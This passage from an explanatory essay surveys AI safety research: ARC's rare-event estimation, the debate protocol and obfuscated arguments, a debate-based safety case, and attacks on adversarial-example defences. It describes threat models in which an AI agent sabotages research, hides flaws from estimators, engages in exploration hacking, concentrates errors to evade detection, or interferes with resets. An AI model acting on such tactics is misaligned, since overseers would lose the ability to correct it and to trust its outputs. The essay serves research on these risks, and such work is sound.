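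Its weak point was again the assumption of independence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts needn't be independent, particularly since language models' activations contain extreme outliers. In the paper's experiments, the resulting errors were mostly overestimates, which cause false alarms. The hidden sabotage in the earlier example leads to an underestimate, which is much more dangerous.

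The centre then moved to simpler networks so that it could prove results about them. In a *multilayer perceptron*, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network, with random weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the known distribution of the inputs. Layer by layer, it calculates the approximate means of the activations, how the activations vary together, and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution.

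They proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). The proof assumes that the function applied in each layer is a polynomial. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the most detailed statistics started to lose to sampling.

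Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, their typical error was under 30% for events that happen roughly once in 570,000 samples, which a sample of 5,695 would probably miss. This is the best evidence so far that calculation can find what sampling misses, but it applies only to random networks. When they used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

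### A contest that sampling won

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve on these methods. The contest allowed any approach, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* confidently predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and gave entrants enough computation to run each network roughly 65,000 times.

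The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement by AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. Depth was a problem for the alternatives to sampling, because small errors carry over from each layer to the next. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that one of the centre's own methods was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at 32. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, by another participant, compares a sampling-free method with plain sampling using the same amount of computation. The table gives the method's squared error divided by that of sampling, so figures below 1 mean the method was more accurate.

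| Layers | 64 neurons wide | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make the centre's kind of method more competitive. That is reasonable if the purpose is to develop the method, but a win for calculation under those conditions wouldn't overturn the result of the first phase.

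The contest also scored estimates of *average* outputs, which sampling does well. A better way of sampling for averages might not help estimate the probability of an event that never appears in the sample. So the first phase is evidence against the centre's expectation about which algorithms would win, but weaker evidence about whether calculation can help with rare catastrophes.

### If nobody can read the finished network

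Cryptography provides a hard counterexample to the whole approach. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Winer wrote that most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program, including a neural network. He concluded that if someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless in the worst case.

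The counterexample makes a pessimistic assumption, since ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble anything. But the centre wants estimates that stay accurate even for a model that someone has optimised to hide its flaws. It therefore hopes to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, much as a person who saw a program before it was scrambled could still know what it does. If the model learns a scientific fact that people don't know, that fact goes into the advice too, so the estimator can account for plans that rely on it.

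This is a good reply in principle, because the obfuscation argument applies only to someone who has nothing but the finished weights. But the reply offers no method for recognising structure while it is forming. Winer acknowledges that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says that good small examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

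### What is missing

Even with the right advice, the centre would need to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, rather than random numbers. Winer thinks sampling these inputs is a safe way to learn about them because, while training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, nothing has shaped the world that way. An outside mathematician objects in *ARC's research agenda* that AI systems now write many of the inputs other models receive. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the essay as AI-assisted, so its account of other people's views deserves some caution.) The claim about inputs seems right, but sampling would still show how common they are. The objection is more serious if developers also want to learn human preferences from these inputs.

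The detector is a bigger gap. If there is a false picture in front of the vault's camera, a detector that uses only the video reports that all is well. A perfect estimator would then calculate, correctly, that the detector almost never reports a catastrophe. Estimates that take less compute don't help here. The centre's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would identify why the model's outputs normally look good and flag any that look good for a different reason. Winer says that nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture and that it is mostly a low priority. The outside essay notes that it might also miss a model that had been pretending throughout training, because pretending would then be the normal reason its outputs look good.

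David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre from late 2023 to early 2025, doubts that it is clear what the centre's explanations should explain. A language model has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but this fact about the world can't be derived from the network's structure. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that once some things in a network need no explanation, it is unclear which things do. Someone who had since returned to the centre replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer and more falsifiable answers, though perhaps not more comforting ones. According to the outside essay, Matolcsi gives the full plan almost no chance of success, while the centre's researchers usually give its ambitious version 10–20%.

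Testing also misses triggers that developers can't produce. A model might misbehave only when shown the prime factors of a particular huge number. It could check them with one multiplication, but developers couldn't find them for a test, and they would be too unlikely to appear in ordinary inputs to train against. The Alignment Research Center wants its search to cover input distributions that nobody could sample from, including ones in which the factors are common. Only a method that doesn't depend on samples could do this, so such triggers are one of the better arguments for the centre's approach.

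### From random networks to trained ones

In its proofs, the centre has replaced a worst-case goal with an average-case one. A bound on the average error over random weights allows very large errors on networks that are rare among random ones, and any trained network is extremely rare among them. Cryptographers have proved for some lattice problems that solving random instances would also solve the hardest ones, but the centre has no comparable theorem for networks.

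The conjecture itself is still close to a worst-case claim. It covers every setting of the weights (or, in the practical version, every training method) and averages only over the questions asked and the randomness in training. If Shlegeris is right that training isn't an adversary, averaging over its randomness weakens the claim only a little.

Winer describes the proposed bridge as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. With the right advice, a trained network that looks bizarre among all random networks might look typical of a much narrower group, such as networks that share a certain structure but are otherwise random. We could then learn something useful about the trained network from an average-case theorem about that group. If no such advice exists, or no one can find it in time, the theorems apply only to networks that nobody would deploy. The centre has started on the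 smallest version of this problem, networks with two layers of weights in which training adjusts only the second. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but not a solution.

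## Can a hard counterexample be answered years later?

*AI debate* is a proposal for helping people judge answers from models that know more than they do. Researchers described a serious counterexample to it in 2020 but kept working on the proposal, so we can follow what happened to the counterexample over the next six years.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each AI answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave "the most true, useful information". One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty should be the winning strategy, and training should teach the AIs to be honest.

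In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows only this line of argument, so the judge never compares other things, such as the beaches. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, this one line is evidence about all the others they could have followed.

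This could even settle a dispute about how many primes there are below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

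But Bob has to know every time which half is wrong. Irving and his co-authors assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and proved that a judge with modest computing power can then reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class covers problems that need a reasonable amount of memory but may take an impossibly long time to solve.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they added *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute.

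They had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the flawed step.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Both debaters can run a quick test to show that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the number is prime. It divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but can only guess which one. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten more. After six rounds, there is a one in a million chance that the range the honest debater has chosen contains the factor.

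The judge can't rule against every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can look the same. The honest debater's case is a proof that the quick test works, and the opponent can say that the proof contains a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right. If each step independently has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right, but if each has a 0.2% chance, it is only about 14% likely to be right. A judge who reads only a few steps can't tell these cases apart.

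Barnes and Christiano didn't think factoring itself would cause trouble, since judges could learn to distrust that particular argument. They worried more that they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After ten such claims, a debater with a wrong answer has on average five false statements to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

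People have produced this counterexample, so it doesn't require a more capable AI. It pessimistically assumes that the honest debater may know the answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and that these may not help find the mistake in an argument written for laypeople. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. Later theorists made progress by working on these two exceptions.

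### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dealt with arguments short enough to write out in full. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find the flaw by checking each step itself. The trick with the ranges fails because the dishonest debater would have to list more than 10^300 possible factors.

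"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge evaluates a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

People don't always agree, so a second protocol handles uncertain judgements. Suppose an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one of them. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction. The protocol works efficiently only if small errors in such predictions don't add up to a different conclusion.

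These results settle the case where a debater can write out the whole argument. However, Barnes and Christiano had already noted that a model trained to imitate a human could check such arguments step by step. The 2023 protocols need far less human judgement and come with a proof, but they don't cover the enormous arguments that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscation in those arguments as an open problem.

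### Letting the honest side be unsure

The same three researchers returned to long arguments two years later. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the honest opponent to find the flaw. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
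3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

Alice earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large. In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so the range she picks is probably empty, and Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. In the next round he gives each smaller range a 1% chance, so her obfuscated argument earns her almost nothing.

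The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her from gaining on average from wrong answers and who needs only a limited multiple of her computation. That multiple can be large, because the proven bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so training would have to find him some other way.

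An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can find a *stable* argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts can't produce a large doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, and the claim is that a majority do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. Compare an argument with 100 steps that are all necessary. If exactly one step is wrong and it could equally well be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail. Here ρ is 100.

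Bob can therefore defeat a correct 100-step proof by doubting every step a little. The protocol rejects delicate arguments whether they are true or false, because it can't distinguish between them. The paper defends this by arguing that we should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems right for drug trials, but less so for mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof. The paper suggests that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs.

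Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the method. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, which rejecting both doesn't do. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

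According to the July 2026 revision, an earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and fixed it with a different definition. The repaired proof keeps the original idea but depends on a different assumption.

### A limit on better rules

The July 2026 revision still guaranteed good results only on average over questions, and it suggested that this restriction was probably unavoidable. In October, four of its six authors published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol without the restriction. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of her argument.

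Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and therefore a majority do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has a better than one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 papers support it, being wrong about just one means there is no majority, and his chance of finding an error could be as low as one in 50.

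If the argument has five levels like the first example, Bob catches a lie on average at least once in every 4^5, or 1,024, debates. About 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every paper at every level would take 99^5 judgements, or more than nine billion.

Li and colleagues also proved that other protocols can't do much better if they use human judgement only by asking it questions. If an argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, a checker must ask at least 800 questions to be right 90% of the time. This proof is more informative about the 2020 counterexample than another failed repair would have been, because it rules out a large class of repairs at once. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could escape the limit by using Bob's own ability to solve the problem.

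| Argument for a true answer | Written out in full (2023) | Broken down as the debate goes on (2025 and 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short enough to write out | Honest side can win | Honest side can win if the argument is stable |
| Too long to write out, but stable | Not covered | Honest side can win |
| Too long to write out, with every step necessary | Not covered | Rejected |

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. One of its two main results also requires that the conclusion stay the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The other relies on those judgements having a special mathematical structure, which seems unlikely in real people.

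### A counterexample as a line in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a sealed datacentre and might sabotage the results. The company would have to defend four claims:

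1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The sketch attaches evidence to these claims, along with *defeaters*, statements that would undermine the evidence if true. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, and the proposed evidence against them is a proof about the protocol. That proof needs stability, but the sketch leaves the space for evidence of stability blank. The sketch also has no reliable way to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

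One of the defeaters is that a debater can give the same term different meanings in different subclaims. Barnes and Christiano had fixed this problem with cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate, the repair for obfuscation, has no cross-examination, so the problem came back.

Researchers learn what they need to test when they turn a counterexample into an explicit condition, a move the philosopher Imre Lakatos described in mathematics. This doesn't make the condition any more likely to hold. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

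The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed across runs, not just on their average rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 1%, or ten expected errors, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But an agent that concentrated its errors could make 50 in every fifth run and none in the others, with the same average. The sketch treats each error as the most harmful one available and relies on resetting the datacentre between runs to prevent coordination. According to the sketch, the agent might still interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating.

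*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly presented safety cases as justifications after development. Engineers in established safety-critical industries instead use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Testing the assumptions

Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that watching a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not significantly improve accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group methods significantly helped AI judges.

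This is encouraging evidence about human judges, although individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The result for AI judges matters because the safety case uses a model to simulate human judges during training. If the model doesn't change its verdict when a person would, it could reward the wrong debater.

Random mistakes by judges should largely cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges on questions with known answers. If they do, training could teach debaters to use them, and the theorems would not protect against this because they take the human answers as given.

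The first claim, that training teaches good play, also looks doubtful at present. One attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The researchers blamed a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn, not just a lack of scale. A proof that a winning honest strategy exists is not much use if models can't learn it through training, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on methods like debate.

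Honest debaters might not be safe either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information through the transcript that it shouldn't. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Michael rejects the argument that you could solve alignment by asking a truthful model what the right thing to do is.

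### If debate worked perfectly

Even if every assumption about training and stability held, the theorems would still define the correct answer as the one that human judgements support when someone follows the argument to its end. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated people judge each branch. Debate approximates the result with less computation, so if this process gives a wrong answer, a perfect debate will give it too.

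Debate could well fail under ontology mismatch, when the AI's concepts don't correspond to ours. For example, the thief in the ELK vault might use the transistor trick, whose effects the AI can predict but can't explain. Alice says that the diamond is safe because the camera shows it, the doors stayed shut and every alarm is quiet, and the judge agrees with each point. Bob knows that the diamond is gone, but he can't break his reason into steps that a person could check. This is the ELK report's argument against AI-assisted science, applied to debate.

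The consequences depend on which side lacks an argument. If Alice knows something true but can't justify it to people, the company gets no answer and loses some of the AI's usefulness. If Bob can't explain himself, and everything people can check favours Alice, the company gets a false answer that it has reason to trust. Better debating rules can't prevent this, because they can only make the result match what people would conclude from the same evidence.

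## What became of defences that stopped only weak attacks?

Nobody can yet test debate on the systems it was designed for. But image classifiers are already available to attack, and for about a decade researchers have published defences for them and then broken each other's. The attacks use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong.

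A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of photographs it still gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes, so the test measures the worst case over changes but the average over photographs. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary classifier that gets 94.78% of the unaltered photographs right but has a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

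Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images it fails to break. That count is only an upper limit on how many images the defence protects, because a better attack might break more. Many of the mistakes in this field came from treating the upper limit as the true number.

### Hiding the way to a wrong answer

Defensive distillation trains a network to reproduce an earlier network's output probabilities. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it withstood two known attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that the defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They designed three new attacks, which succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

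*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the original tests had misled people. Most attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's probabilities, then change the image in the most promising direction. The network computes those probabilities from a score for each category, and distillation makes the scores much larger. Suppose there are two categories. If their scores differ by 5, the network gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.3%, and a small change to the image still changes that probability measurably. If they differ by 100, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the attack has no direction to follow.

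Carlini and Wagner shrank the network's scores by dividing them all by the same number. With this and two other minor changes to a standard attack, they fooled the network on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. The division doesn't change which score is highest, so the network would have given the same wrong answers without it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on a similar effect, which the paper calls *obfuscated gradients* (unrelated to the obfuscated arguments in debate). The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The table shows three of the seven, with the accuracy under attack that their inventors had reported. The first also used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images.

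| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the original test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encode brightness in discrete steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | The attack coped badly with the steps |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% | 0% | The attack prepared for only a few fixed random patterns |
| Rebuild the image to look more typical | 46% | 9% | Nobody attacked the whole system, because the calculation seemed too hard |

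The paper that introduced the second defence called an attack on a larger set of random patterns "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of patterns at each step was enough to defeat the defence.

The first defence's own results showed that something was wrong with the attack used to test it. That attack had full access to the defended network and left accuracy at 80%, while an attack that used a different network, without that access, reduced it to 67%. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so full access should never make an attack weaker. The brightness steps also made the network less robust, since adversarial training without them kept accuracy higher under a strong attack, at about 47%. The inventors had trained their network against their own weak attack, so it didn't learn to resist a strong one.

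Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of the other two defences below what had been claimed. One was adversarial training. The inventors of the other had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, against smaller changes to the input.

### Adaptive attacks that nobody had adapted

Researchers responded by testing defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although almost all had been through such tests, and found that most added no robustness.

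Researchers had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. Others had their attack maximize a quantity that did not reliably track misclassification, so even a perfect search could end on an image that the network classified correctly. The successful attacks were simpler than those they replaced and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people tested defences, and that no automatic procedure would fix it.

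Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety rather than at random, so we can't infer from their result what share of all published defences would fail. But they chose them before knowing which would break, and each had passed peer review at a major conference. This strongly suggests that an inventor's failure to break their own defence was weak evidence that nobody could break it.

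Image defences were still failing in 2024, when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that a new one had very little robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues describe similar failures in 2025 tests of defences for language models.

A failed idea can still be worth revisiting. According to the 2024 evaluation, adversarial training revived an approach that earlier researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed.

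Some of the broken defences may have done a little good. A robust accuracy of 0% means that every image has at least one harmful change, but it doesn't measure how many. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measures how scarce the harmful changes are. Under one limit on the attacker, older defences seemed only to have hidden the signal that attacks follow, but under another, hiding the signal didn't explain their whole effect. Scarcity helps if the changes arise by accident, but it helps much less against someone who is looking for them, for the reason Shlegeris gave about ten people checking an AI's plans.

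### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training lasted. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the developer looks for the network weights θ that minimize

average over images x of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

where L measures how wrong the network is. At each step of training, an attack searches for the most harmful change to each image, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. Mądry and colleagues hoped for security against a defined class of attackers, namely those who follow the gradient, rather than against a list of known attacks.

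Progress since then has been slow but real. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench's table, whose newest entries date from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the best figure is 59.68%, even though the attacker may change each value by only half as much. The best CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.68% of the unaltered photographs right, so an attacker can still make it misclassify a further fifth or so of the photographs with changes that people would hardly see.

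Even these figures may fall. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for one of the top CIFAR-10 classifiers under a standard set of attacks, while RobustBench lists what appears to be the same classifier at 73.10%. The RobustBench figure is probably lower because outsiders can submit results from better attacks. The difference is enough to move the classifier from first place to second.

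Adversarially trained classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared 96 of them, all for CIFAR-10, with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design and found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Their robustness also doesn't extend to every kind of damage. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to the photographs, an ordinary classifier scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage, but a developer who had looked only at the ranking would not have expected such low scores in fog.

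RobustBench made its standard test more reliable by excluding defences that use randomness, run a search for each image, or leave attacks without a gradient to follow. Except for those that came with a proof, such defences had often made attacks harder to run without making networks more robust.

### What a certificate covers

*Randomized smoothing* turns an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the size of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. If p is above one half, no change to the image of length less than

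R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the *certified radius*.

The guarantee holds because moving the image shifts all its noisy copies together, and their new distribution largely overlaps the old one. At worst, a move of length d lowers the share of copies that get the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. If 84% of the copies get the same answer, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the radius R is about σ.

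The developer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%, and the radius is about 2.7σ. With a million copies in agreement, it would be only about 4.5σ. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

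Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of length less than 0.5. No future attack within that limit can lower the figure, a guarantee the broken defences lacked. But the limit is very small. Changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range is enough to reach it. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by about a third of one step out of 255. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and changes the values there by half their range makes a change of length 19, nearly forty times the limit.

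A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by finding altered images that a smoothed classifier gets wrong. It measures the strength of each attack by the certified radius of the wrong answer, within which the classifier is guaranteed to repeat the mistake.

Real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its harm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the small-change test highly limited but still defend it, because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. Like an easy counterexample, the test counts heavily against a defence that fails it, but a defence that passes still needs harder tests.

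### A filter for violent stories

Redwood Research tried to work without the limit on changes. Christiano had proposed the project, which aimed to build a system that would never fail catastrophically. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a story in which someone gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. People can recognize an injury when they read about one, so the experiment left out the problem ELK addresses.

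The researchers trained a first classifier on ordinary examples and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the failures to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

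The filter was also very strict, blocking any continuation with a score above about 0.2%. It discarded about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the language model could write replacements, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before the three rounds | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
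| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first measure couldn't have shown much progress, because even a perfect classifier would have beaten the original by only two examples. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold, which the original classifier also had.

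The time to find a failure did increase, by more than chance would explain. But Athalye and colleagues had warned against this kind of measure. If an attack takes one second on one defence and ten seconds on another that is otherwise equally robust, they wrote, the robustness "*has not increased*". That is clearly right for software that can run all night. People can't keep going as long, so doubling the effort they need has some value against those who give up easily. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 18 failures instead of 37. But for a system that must never fail, the first failure matters far more than the other 17, and the contractor would find it only 13 minutes later. If the time doubled again every three rounds, it would take about 40 rounds to reach a full working year per failure, and nobody has shown that the doubling would continue.

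The failures showed better signs of progress. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions, and the passages that fooled it also fooled its predecessors, so the training had removed old failures without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a sample of ten passages that fooled the original classifier, the worst revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that someone's father had died. One researcher rated the passages without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

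But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifiers, they found worse failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries. The contractors had therefore found milder failures partly because of how they searched. The experiment shows progress against people who search in roughly the way the training anticipated, but very little progress towards a classifier with no serious failures. The researchers acknowledged that failures remained and asked for stronger attacks.

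### Rules for the next evaluation

Researchers drew several rules from these failures. Most of the following come from Carlini and colleagues, and some from Athalye and colleagues:

1. **State the claim exactly.** Say what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence that claims to resist small changes isn't broken by a large one, though the large one may show that the claim has little practical use.
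2. **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** Cryptographers follow the same principle, and keep only an easily replaced key secret.
3. **Try to break it.** Once the design is final, the inventors should stop defending it and look for the attack most likely to defeat it. If they then change the design, they have to attack it again.
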